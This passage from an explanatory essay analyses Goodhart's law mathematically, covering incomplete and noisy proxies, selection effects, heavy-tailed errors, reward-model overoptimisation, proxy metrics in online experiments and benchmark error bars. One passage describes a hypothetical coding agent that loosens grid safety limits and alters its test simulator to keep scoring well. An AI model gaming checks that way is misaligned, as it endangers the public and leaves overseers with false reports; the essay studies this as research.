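| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | −18 |

At x = 4, the proxy has made 80% of its total gain and the target is no lower than at the start. Increasing x by the remaining quarter of a unit lowers y by two units.

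The gradient of U is (1, 1) and the gradient of M is (1, 0), so the angle between them is 45 degrees everywhere and gives no sign of the problem. As in Karwowski and colleagues' environments, the target falls only after the search reaches a boundary and turns along it.

The search ends in the same state wherever it starts, so whether that state is an improvement depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, the target rises from 4 to 6 as the spare budget is used up, then falls to 4.25, so the search overoptimises but still ends slightly better than it began. From x = 2 and y = 4, where the budget is already fully used, the target rises along the boundary from 6, peaks at 6.64 when x = y, then falls to 4.25, lower than it started.

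### When the loss has no limit

In Neth's example, U stops falling at 4.25 only because y can't go below zero. If y could fall to −10, U would end at about −5.7. Theorem 2 gives the general condition under which losses grow without limit as the lower bounds are relaxed.

The condition is that, for every level u, the states within the budget that have a target of at least u form a compact set. This means that the set includes its own edges and is bounded, so moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or takes the target below u. (The condition ignores the lower bounds on the features.) If it holds, then fully optimising any incomplete proxy takes the target to u or below, for any u, however bad, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, one can construct an incomplete proxy and a way of fully optimising it that doesn't permanently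 lower the target.

The proof of the first part uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. Slightly reducing an unmentioned feature in that state frees resources to increase a measured one. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set, where the target is below u. A search that maximises the proxy must therefore also end outside the set.

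Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain what makes the condition likely in terms of a feature's sensitivity, which is the slope of the target with respect to the feature divided by the slope of the cost. Sensitivity measures how much U rises for each unit of budget spent on that feature. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows. In Neth's example, the sensitivity of x is proportional to 2^(−x). Along the boundary, U rises as long as the search moves budget to the more sensitive feature, which here is the smaller one.

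Leaving a feature out of the proxy can be harmless where returns don't diminish. In Neth's example, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the target is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to the target. Fully optimising the proxy still takes x to its minimum, which is also the best state for the target.

One of Neth's two objections to using compactness to explain when proxies fail is that the theorem predicts harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, yet the search from x = 2 and y = 2 ends with the target higher than it started. The target would end lower only if y could fall below about −0.26.

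The other objection is that compactness excludes every target that has a worst possible level. Replacing U with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))) keeps the ranking of states but confines the target to values between 0 and 1. Every feasible state then has a target of at least 0. Without the lower bounds, those states extend downwards indefinitely, so the condition fails. But the search on x still takes the same path, and the target rises and falls at the same points. The objection matters for many ordinary targets. For example, pupils can't know less than nothing, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to a school, though the school could still lose most of what it values.

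### Conditions for ending worse off

Neth proposes two conditions that don't require unlimited losses. One is Minimal Balance, which holds if, in every state that is best for the target, at least one feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, fully optimising the proxy takes all the omitted features to their minimum, so it can't reach a best state if Minimal Balance holds. Neth supports the condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a fair bargain would hardly leave all the others with nothing.

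Actual Balance holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy must then lead to a worse state than the starting one.

The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance, because y is 3.32 in the best state. To check Actual Balance, we need the best state with y = 0, which is the endpoint where U is 4.25. A start at x = 3 and y = 3 has a U of 6, so Actual Balance holds and optimising x must eventually do harm. A start at x = 2 and y = 2 has a U of 4, so Actual Balance fails and U ends higher than it started. All else equal, a school that already does well on the things its tests ignore has more to lose from optimising its scores.

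Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less of the target than Compactness, which presupposes a numerical scale, fixed up to the usual rescaling. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked as better or worse than the start, and the ranking can be incomplete. Minimal Balance requires even less, since it depends only on which states are best. So someone who doubts that learning can be expressed as a number can still accept both conditions.

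Where the target has a scale, Neth measures a proxy's loss against both the best state and the starting state. In the example, fully optimising x loses 2.40 compared with the best state. It loses 1.75 compared with a start at x = 3 and y = 3, but gains 0.25 compared with a start at x = 2 and y = 2. Finding and maximising the true target would be better than fully optimising the proxy if doing so used up less than 2.40 in the same units.

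Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the only other step is Theorem 1. It is still useful because people can often judge whether it holds without measuring the target. A school's staff would ask whether a school with no music, or no history, would be worse than their present one, however good its reading and arithmetic became. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. If its papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for the loss. Such extremes may be easier to judge than whether learning rose last term. But people can't use Actual Balance to predict when the decline will start.

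### Proxies that mention every feature

Adding the missing features to the proxy may not solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every feature the target depends on but may trade the features off at the wrong rates. Fully optimising such a proxy leads to the frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise without another falling. They prove that, when the achievable states are bounded, some proxy of this kind brings the target to a given level or below if and only if the target is that low somewhere on the frontier.

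In Neth's example, U is lowest on the frontier at the two corners, where it is 4.25. A badly weighted proxy can therefore do as much damage as one that leaves y out, but no more. The amount of damage depends on the error in the weights. Let the proxy be M = wx + y, where the correct value of w is 1. On the boundary, M is highest where 2^(x−y) = w, unless y reaches zero first.

| Weight on x | Final x | Final y | Final U |
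|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Overrating x by a factor of two loses only 0.17, compared with 2.40 for ignoring y. When returns diminish like this, giving a missing feature even a rough weight prevents most of the loss.

On a straight frontier, a small error in the proxy can lower the target as much as a large one. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 10 and the target is 2x + y, which is highest at 20 when everything goes to x. Maximising the proxy x + 2y puts everything into y and leaves the target at 10. Maximising x + 1.01y has the same result. Cross and colleagues stress that their results show only that damaging proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

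### What the remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that doesn't change any feature the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, a search that holds y at 3 runs out of budget with U at 6.58, before reaching the decline. If the proxy measures only one feature, we need to know only that the target rises with it, but if it measures several, it must trade them off as the target does when the unmeasured features stay at their present levels.

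Ensuring that a robot leaves features alone is much harder when nobody has measured or even listed them. Keeping those features constant may also be a bad idea. Another of the NeurIPS referees imagined a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. To keep the height constant, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a proposal to compare the world with how it would have been without the robot. By that standard the tree could grow, but someone would have to predict how the world would have been.

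Their other remedy is for a person to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. This can't guarantee any benefit if the robot is free to waste resources, because it could destroy much of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in a measured one. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned feature only to free resources for measured ones. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, with the right trade-offs between them, then any small enough efficient improvement in the proxy also raises the target, because it moves resources from features where they do less good to features where they do more.

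For example, starting from x = y = 3, the robot could raise x until the budget runs out at x = 3.58. The more sensitive feature is then y, so the person makes y the proxy, and the robot moves back along the boundary. At x = y = 3.32, the two sensitivities are equal, and the person stops the robot at this best state.

With more features, switching proxies guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies does reach the best outcome if the target U is concave (diminishing returns) and the cost C is convex (increasing marginal cost). At each stage the robot changes only the most sensitive and least sensitive features. Suppose three features start at 4, 3 and 2, the target is their sum, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 28, which the starting values use up. Lowering the first feature and raising the third until both are 3.32 raises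 the target from 9 to 9.64. Trading the second against one of those raises it to 9.66. Further trades bring it towards the maximum of 9.67, where each feature takes a third of the budget.

But sensitivity depends partly on the slope of the target, so estimating it requires some knowledge of the target. The referee who raised the case of the tree pointed out that anyone who knew the true target could use it as the proxy. Neth agrees, and adds that the method requires measuring every feature at some stage, even though the proxy was used because those measurements weren't available. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because choosing which features to include requires only a ranking of sensitivities. A head teacher may be confident that another hour of music would do more good than another hour of past papers, without being able to put a number on either. The school would still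 need some way to tell whether its music teaching was improving. The method also works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from changing its proxy.

The rule of stopping once the target falls requires the least information, just the sign of the change. From x = 3 and y = 3, someone who noticed the decline at once would stop with the target at 6.58, the same result as leaving y untouched. But the decline speeds up, so if they noticed only when x had reached 4, the whole gain would be gone, and another quarter of a unit of x would lower the target by a further 1.75. The early-stopping rule for reinforcement learning does not wait for a decline, but it needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and the target.

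Even the direction of a change in the target can be hard to interpret. Neth notes that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed, and that the target may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. A school whose pupils learned less during a pandemic can't conclude that its new timetable was a mistake. It would have to estimate what they would have learned under the old one. Watching several proxies can help, but they may all leave out the same feature.

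### Missing information and limited pressure

People can't always list the features they care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* therefore measures what a proxy leaves out in bits of information about the true reward. One of its examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them and modify the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could penalise this trick once they knew about it, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

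An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, unrelated to what people want, may rearrange the world and do enormous damage. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two robots. To keep a fully capable agent at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D is how far the threshold is above the level reached by maximising an arbitrary reward. Each possible outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages.

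Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary reward achieves about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. The paper suggests that the coding agent's proxy would actually need far more, because specifying even one outcome might take terabytes.

This conclusion depends on assuming that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a value, so p becomes the chance of reaching a group. It argues that a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome, but this is doubtful for broad groups. If people value all futures with a working grid about equally, a capable agent can almost always reach one of them, so p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to about 4 bits. A bound that small no longer shows that a safe proxy is out of reach, though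 it doesn't prove that a few bits would be enough.

The proof of Goldilocks' law, the paper's result about low optimisation pressure, shows that even a very uninformative proxy can help. The agent starts with a default mix of policies, chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. It multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λm), where m is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise, where η can be tiny. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward at first grows at η times the average variance of true value among the default policies.

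Suppose there are two equally likely default policies, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, so the variance is 0.25. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the expected true reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.5025. This gain is small, but it requires only that the default policies differ in true value and that the proxy contains some information about the difference.

But the proof is about a proxy with random errors, and leaving out a feature causes systematic ones. In Neth's example, there is no spare budget at x = 4 and y = 2, so even slight optimisation pressure on x from there lowers the target from the first step, at a rate of 3 per unit of x. Optimising y instead would raise the target, at first by 0.75 per unit of y.

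## Random error in the proxy and the effect of selection

A proxy can include every feature the target depends on, with the right weights, and still give wrong scores. Part of the error in a school's average score changes from test to test, because different pupils are ill and different questions come up. If the standard deviation of this part is 2 points for one test, it is 0.5 for the average of 16 independent tests and 0.1 for the average of 400. But if the pupils have practised a kind of question that appears on every paper, and the practice adds 3 points without any learning, the average of 400 tests is still 3 points too high.

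Whether an error stays constant or averages out depends on which part of the measurement is repeated. Marking the same scripts repeatedly averages out the examiners' inconsistencies, but not the luck of which questions came up. Repeatedly setting new papers averages out both, but not the effect of the practice.

### Noise and shrinking steps

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed in 1951 that a search can succeed even if every measurement it uses is noisy. Their method, stochastic approximation, takes smaller and smaller steps. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the search can reach the answer from any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the accumulated noise dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions.

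In the earlier example, the proxy M is highest at x = 1 and the target U = −x²/2 is highest at x = 0. The proxy's slope is 1 − x, and we can add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each measurement of it. If the step size at step n is 1/n, the position after n steps is exactly 1 plus the average of the n errors. The search is typically 0.2 away from 1 after 100 steps and 0.02 away after 10,000. The target still ends 0.5 below its maximum, as it would without noise. The noise therefore slows the search but doesn't change where it ends, which is determined by the fixed error in the proxy's slope. If the step size were always 0.1 instead, the position would keep varying around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.46.

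Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz extended the method in 1952 to searches that can measure only the score. At each step, the search estimates the slope from the difference in score between two points, a distance c on either side of its current position. A small c magnifies the noise, because the same error is divided by a smaller number, while a large c gives the average slope over a wide interval instead of the slope at the current point. The distance therefore has to shrink to zero slowly, for example as 1/n^(1/4) with steps of 1/n.

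### Keeping whatever scores higher

A school either adopts a textbook or doesn't, so it can't keep making its changes smaller. Suppose each change the staff try would raise or lower learning by 1 point. They score the school with and without the change, and keep the change if the school scores higher with it. If each score has noise of standard deviation 2, the difference between the two scores has noise of standard deviation √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. The staff then keep 64% of the changes that raise learning and 36% of those that lower it.

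If half of the staff's ideas are good, learning rises by 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.14 points per idea. If only a tenth are good, it falls by 0.26 points per idea (0.1 × 0.64 − 0.9 × 0.36 = −0.26). The loop raises learning only if more than 36% of the ideas are good. The staff wouldn't see the problem in their records, because they keep a change only when it wins. With a tenth of the ideas good, the changes they keep appear to raise the score by about 2 points each but lower learning by an average of 0.67 points.

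Averaging 16 measurements of each score cuts the noise in the difference to 0.71. The staff then keep 92% of good changes and 8% of bad ones, which turns the loss into a gain of about 0.02 per idea. Also requiring a change to win by half a point would triple the gain to 0.06. With a single measurement of each score, the staff would have to require a win of about 8 points for the kept changes to do more good than harm, and fewer than 1% of good changes would pass. If each change had its own fixed error, all 16 measurements would contain it, and the loss would remain 0.26.

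Good ideas usually become rarer as a system improves. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, model a company that keeps adjusting one setting of a product. Each proposal moves the setting one unit up or down with equal chance, and the company launches it if the measured gain exceeds a threshold. Near the best setting, the gains and losses become small but the noise stays the same, so the setting ends up wandering around its best value. When the noise is much larger than the effects, the average final shortfall is

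σα / (4φ(c))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a measured gain, c is the threshold in units of σ, α is the chance that a worthless change passes, and φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. Doubling the noise doubles the final shortfall and the time taken to get there. A lenient threshold that passes 40% of worthless changes leaves a shortfall of 0.26σ. A strict one that passes 5% leaves 0.12σ, but by the same model the search approaches its final state almost four times more slowly. Ting and Hung conclude that companies should be lenient while a product is far from its best and stricter as it matures.

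### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a search scores many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is M = U + W, where U is the candidate's true value and W is an error independent of U. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are u and w. Let k = u/(u + w), and split U into kM and a remainder, U − kM. The covariance of the remainder with M is u − k(u + w), which is zero. Because the remainder and M are jointly normal, they are also independent, so selecting a candidate for its high score leaves the remainder's average at zero. The true value of a candidate with score m therefore averages km.

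If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2 and k is a half. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the top scorer among 100 candidates scores about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55, of which about 1.77 is true value and the rest is random error.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value among them |
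|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score overstates its value by more, but its value also keeps rising. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes this overstatement from regret, the loss from choosing an option that isn't the best, and shows that the right correction depends on which one matters to the decision-maker. With 100 candidates, the overstatement is 1.77 but the regret is only 0.73. A head teacher who has promised parents the winner's full score of 3.55 has a problem with the overstatement, even though the choice was sound.

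Measuring the winner again removes only part of the overstatement if some of the error is fixed. Suppose fixed error and redrawn noise each account for half the variance of w. New measurements of the winner would then average 2.66, which is below the original 3.55 but still above the true value of 1.77. That drop could be mistaken for the full correction. Averaging out all the noise before choosing would raise the winner's true value to 2.05, the most that repeated measurement can achieve.

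The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this overstatement the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. If each option is worth 1 more than the next, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. With gaps of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave much lower disappointments for separated options, such as 0.22 for gaps of 1, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

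Their Bayesian remedy starts from an expectation about how good options of this kind usually are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. In the normal case, this means multiplying the score by k. The adjustment changes only the expectations, not the ranking, if all candidates' scores are equally noisy, but it can also change the choice if some are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A programme tried in one small class scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, so its adjusted value is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6. Another, tried across a district, scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, so its adjusted value is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

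*SAGE* (2026), which improves a language model's prompt in repeated cycles, applies the same correction by shrinking the measured gain of each change it adopts. The shrinkage was substantial because the noise was larger than the spread of true gains. But the shrunken estimate depends on the starting expectation, which may be wrong. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, argue that selection may make Bayesian estimates especially sensitive to that expectation. They add shrinkage factors specific to each experiment to limit the damage from a poor one.

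### When extreme errors are common

The reassuring results in the table above depend on errors being normally distributed, because very large normal errors are extremely rare. Suppose half of all candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and someone keeps only those that score above a threshold t. A candidate worth 1 needs an error above t − 1, while a candidate worth 0 needs one above t. The share of kept candidates that are worth 1 therefore depends on how much rarer errors above t are than errors above t − 1.

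The next table compares three kinds of error: normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors, which exceed t with probability e^(−t), and power-law errors, which exceed t with probability 1/t³ once t is above 1. It gives the average true value of the candidates kept, which would be 0.5 without selection. (Exponential and power-law errors as defined here are never negative, but subtracting a constant from every score would centre them without changing the ranking.)

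| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

If the error is normal, a candidate worth 1 is 110 times as likely to pass a threshold of 5 as a candidate worth 0. If the error is exponential, the ratio is 2.7 at any threshold. If the error follows a power law, the ratio is 1.95 at a threshold of 5 and approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so very strict selection depends almost entirely on error rather than worth.

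Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the two extremes. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Their theorem about useless selection makes three assumptions:

- the target U and the error W are independent, and U has a finite average;
- W is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a huge sum of two such errors almost always comes from one huge error;
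- U has a much lighter tail than W, so that t^p × P(U > t)/P(W > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

The average target value of the selected candidates then returns to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. The theorem with the opposite conclusion also assumes independence, but requires P(W > t + 1)/P(W > t) to tend to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If the target also has a finite average and no upper limit, its average among the selected candidates grows without limit.

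Kwa and colleagues call the bad case "catastrophic", meaning that strong optimisation ends up no better than no optimisation. This outcome is milder than the word suggests. The term was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses one skill while learning another. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that nothing worse can happen if U and the error are independent. For any particular error e, a candidate passes the threshold t only if U is at least t − e. Removing the candidates with the lowest values of U can't lower the average U of those that remain. This holds for every e, so it holds on average.

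But "no optimisation" here means drawing a candidate at random. A school that already does better than the average candidate would do worse if it replaced its methods with a winner that is only average. The target can also fall well below its peak on the way, as in the last column of the table.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same setting through the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring fraction of candidates. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation falls to zero and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative. Their theorems cover several combinations, all with independent errors:

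| Target | Error | Correlation among the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Zero |
| Normal | Normal | Falls to zero, extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Negative, then approaches zero |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the target's | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than the target's | Negative, then approaches zero |

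Selection may have worked even if the correlation among the top scores is zero. With normal errors, the finalists' average target value keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the scores become less useful for telling which finalist is best.

For a target with an upper limit and power-law errors, selection becomes risky when the selected fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and target. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than about the top 14% is risky. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits don't apply to other combinations of target and error distributions. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples where the target also follows a power law, the harm starts only when about one in four million is selected.

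### Errors that depend on the target

Every guarantee so far assumes that good and bad candidates have the same distribution of errors. Suppose half of all plans are worth 1 and get scores between 0 and 2 that average 1, while the rest are worth −10 and score either −30 or 10 with equal chance. The evaluator is unbiased for both kinds, but every plan that scores above 2 is worth −10, whereas a random plan is worth −4.5 on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited by constructing a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the target, but have the thickest tails where the target is worst. As selection gets stricter, the average target value of the selected candidates falls towards minus infinity.

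Making the evaluator more accurate can stop selection from raising the target. Kwa and colleagues consider a target with a standard normal distribution and an error of standard deviation 2. If the error is independent of the target, strict enough selection raises the average target without limit. But if the error is removed for every candidate whose target is outside the range from −1 to 1, a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large error as from an excellent one. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average target as selection becomes stricter. The limit is actually 1, because the better mediocre candidates need a smaller error to reach a high score, but the target still stops rising.

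El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users' preferences shift partly toward whatever it has shown them. The proxy matched the target except that it underestimated this shift, and the two had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the recommender. The version with the highest proxy score had a target value of 986, while the best version had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence that this happens in practice.

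Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in training language models. Developers penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. Take the power-law error above, where one answer in a billion has an error over 1,000. Raising the probability of such answers to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 1.5, at a divergence of only 0.013. Raising the probability of answers with errors over a million to just one in a million gives the same increase at a divergence of 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with any heavy-tailed reward, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while remaining almost identical to the original. If the target is light-tailed, such a model barely improves it. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent, and the target has no upper limit, relaxing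 the penalty raises the target without limit.

Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are too. They also searched for texts that would get extreme rewards from the larger reward model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02. Yet other researchers had found that language models do overoptimise such rewards, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the target.

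Maier and colleagues use mathematical results of this kind to argue that strong optimisation plausibly makes the target fall by default. The theorems show that this can happen even when the proxy and target are highly correlated, but not how often real proxies have the harmful kind of error. A proxy with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, can't have heavy-tailed positive errors if the target has a lower limit. However, limiting a reward can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would ignore the size of very large losses if its reward no longer reflected that size.

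### When a biased proxy chooses better

Sometimes people can measure the target, but so noisily that a proxy is a better guide to it. Internet companies often face this choice. They test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest, but most changes have only tiny effects on long-term outcomes such as whether people keep using the product. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the target. If the noise is independent of the true effects, this equals

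r / √(1 + v/s)

where r is the correlation between a change's true effects on the proxy and on the target, v is the variance of the noise in the measured effect, and s is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. Adding users to the test reduces v but leaves r alone.

Suppose that in a small test the noise variance is nine times the variance of true effects for the target itself, but only half of it for a proxy with r = 0.8. The target's own measurement has a quality of 0.32 and the proxy's is 0.65. If the true effects are normal and centred on zero, the chance of correctly telling whether a change helps follows from the quality:

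| Users in the test | Correct using the measured target | Correct using the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Small test | 60% | 73% |
| 10 times as many | 76% | 79% |
| 100 times as many | 91% | 79% |

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 past tests of a recommendation system to estimate how the true effects on three hand-picked metrics and the long-term outcome vary together. They computed the best weighted average of the metrics for each test's size. On held-out tests, this combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an existing method of combining the same metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. It also agreed more often with the decisions the long-term outcome would have supported, though those decisions relied on noisy measurements because nobody observes the true effects.

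Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, treat choosing a proxy as a trade-off between how often a metric detects a significant effect and how well it correlates with the long-term target. Their target was the number of daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test. Across more than 300 tests of a large recommendation system, the metrics that detected more effects tended to correlate less with the target. They searched for Pareto optimal weighted averages of metrics, where no other weighting did better on one criterion without doing worse on the other. They then chose one and followed it through more than 500 related tests over the next six months.

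The chosen proxy detected significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term measurement of the target did. When the long-term target changed significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term target, and the proxy never showed an effect in the opposite direction. In other analyses, Zito and colleagues found significant contradictions between the proxy and the target, but in fewer than 1% of tests. This is good evidence that the proxy worked for the kinds of changes the company was already making. It is weaker evidence that the proxy would work for a long sequence of changes chosen to raise it, because the method assumes that future changes resemble past ones. Zito and colleagues refit the proxy every five or six months. They recommend keeping a group of users who receive none of the launched changes, so that the company can measure the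 combined effect on the target. They also advise trying larger or longer tests before using a proxy.

When both measurements are available, they can be combined. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives the weighted average that yields the largest expected gain in the target. In a Netflix programme of 15 tests, the target was plays and the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive. At the median size of 5 million users per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users it used only clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays. Chou estimates that both the blend and clicks alone had higher expected returns than plays alone at every test size observed.

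Less noise can make a biased proxy more misleading. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the target. A rule based on measurements of the target wrongly approved 5% of them, regardless of test size. A rule based only on the proxy approved more of them as the tests grew, because larger tests detect real effects on the proxy that don't carry over to the target.

A biased proxy can also be worth using in a long series of changes, even though its bias doesn't average out. In Ting and Hung's model, let d be the distance between the proxy's best setting and the target's, and let v be the average squared distance from the best setting at which a search on the target itself would end up because of noise. If the proxy improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor γ, the search ends in a better state on average when

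d² < v(1 − 1/γ)

With v = 4 and a proxy that doubles the ratio, d can be at most 1.41. Even with no noise, d could be at most 2. The final loss grows with the square of the bias but only in proportion to the noise, so Ting and Hung suggest favouring less biased proxies as a system nears its best.

Choosing a proxy from past tests also means selecting among noisy scores. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, ranked 69 candidate proxies using 262 experiments at the retailer Zalando. Only about 10% of the variation in the measured effects on the target reflected real differences between the changes tested. The proxies and the target also shared some errors, because both were measured on the same customers. If a group happens to contain more keen shoppers, its clicks and purchases both rise, and the proxy appears to track the target better than it does.

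In simulations based on these data, subtracting all of the shared error made the ranking of proxies worse, although it seems the obvious correction. Suppose proxy A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the target's and proxy B's have 0.8, while the shared errors add 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The uncorrected scores differ by 0.8 and the corrected ones by only 0.2, but the noise from having few experiments is as large as before, so ranking the corrected scores as reliably would take sixteen times as many experiments. The correction worsens the ranking only if the better proxies also share more error with the target, as they tended to at Zalando. Other researchers expect the opposite in some cases. For example, clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases, even though keen customers do more of both.

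Provenzano also measured how much shared errors can inflate a chosen proxy's apparent reward. The uncorrected method's apparent reward was 0.562 when the same customers supplied both the proxy's decisions and the evidence of how well those decisions turned out, but 0.249 when different customers supplied the evidence.

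## Benchmark scores as measures of general ability

People who compare AI systems often want to know a system's general ability, meaning how well it would handle the whole range of intellectual tasks someone might give it. Nobody can try every task, so developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. General ability is the target and the benchmark score is the proxy. Developers choose training data and methods by their effect on scores, much as the school chooses textbooks.

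### Error bars on a score

Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set that could have been on the test. The standard error of the score is then

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about 2 points. The same model could easily score 68% or 72% on another 500 questions, and halving the standard error would take 2,000 questions.

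If a developer scores 20 equally good variants with independent errors, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 3.8 points, above their true level. This is the selection effect again, and the top-scoring variant is no better than the others. Variants that answer the same questions have positively correlated errors, which reduces the overestimate. If the correlation is 0.5, the average overestimate is 2.7 points.

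The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

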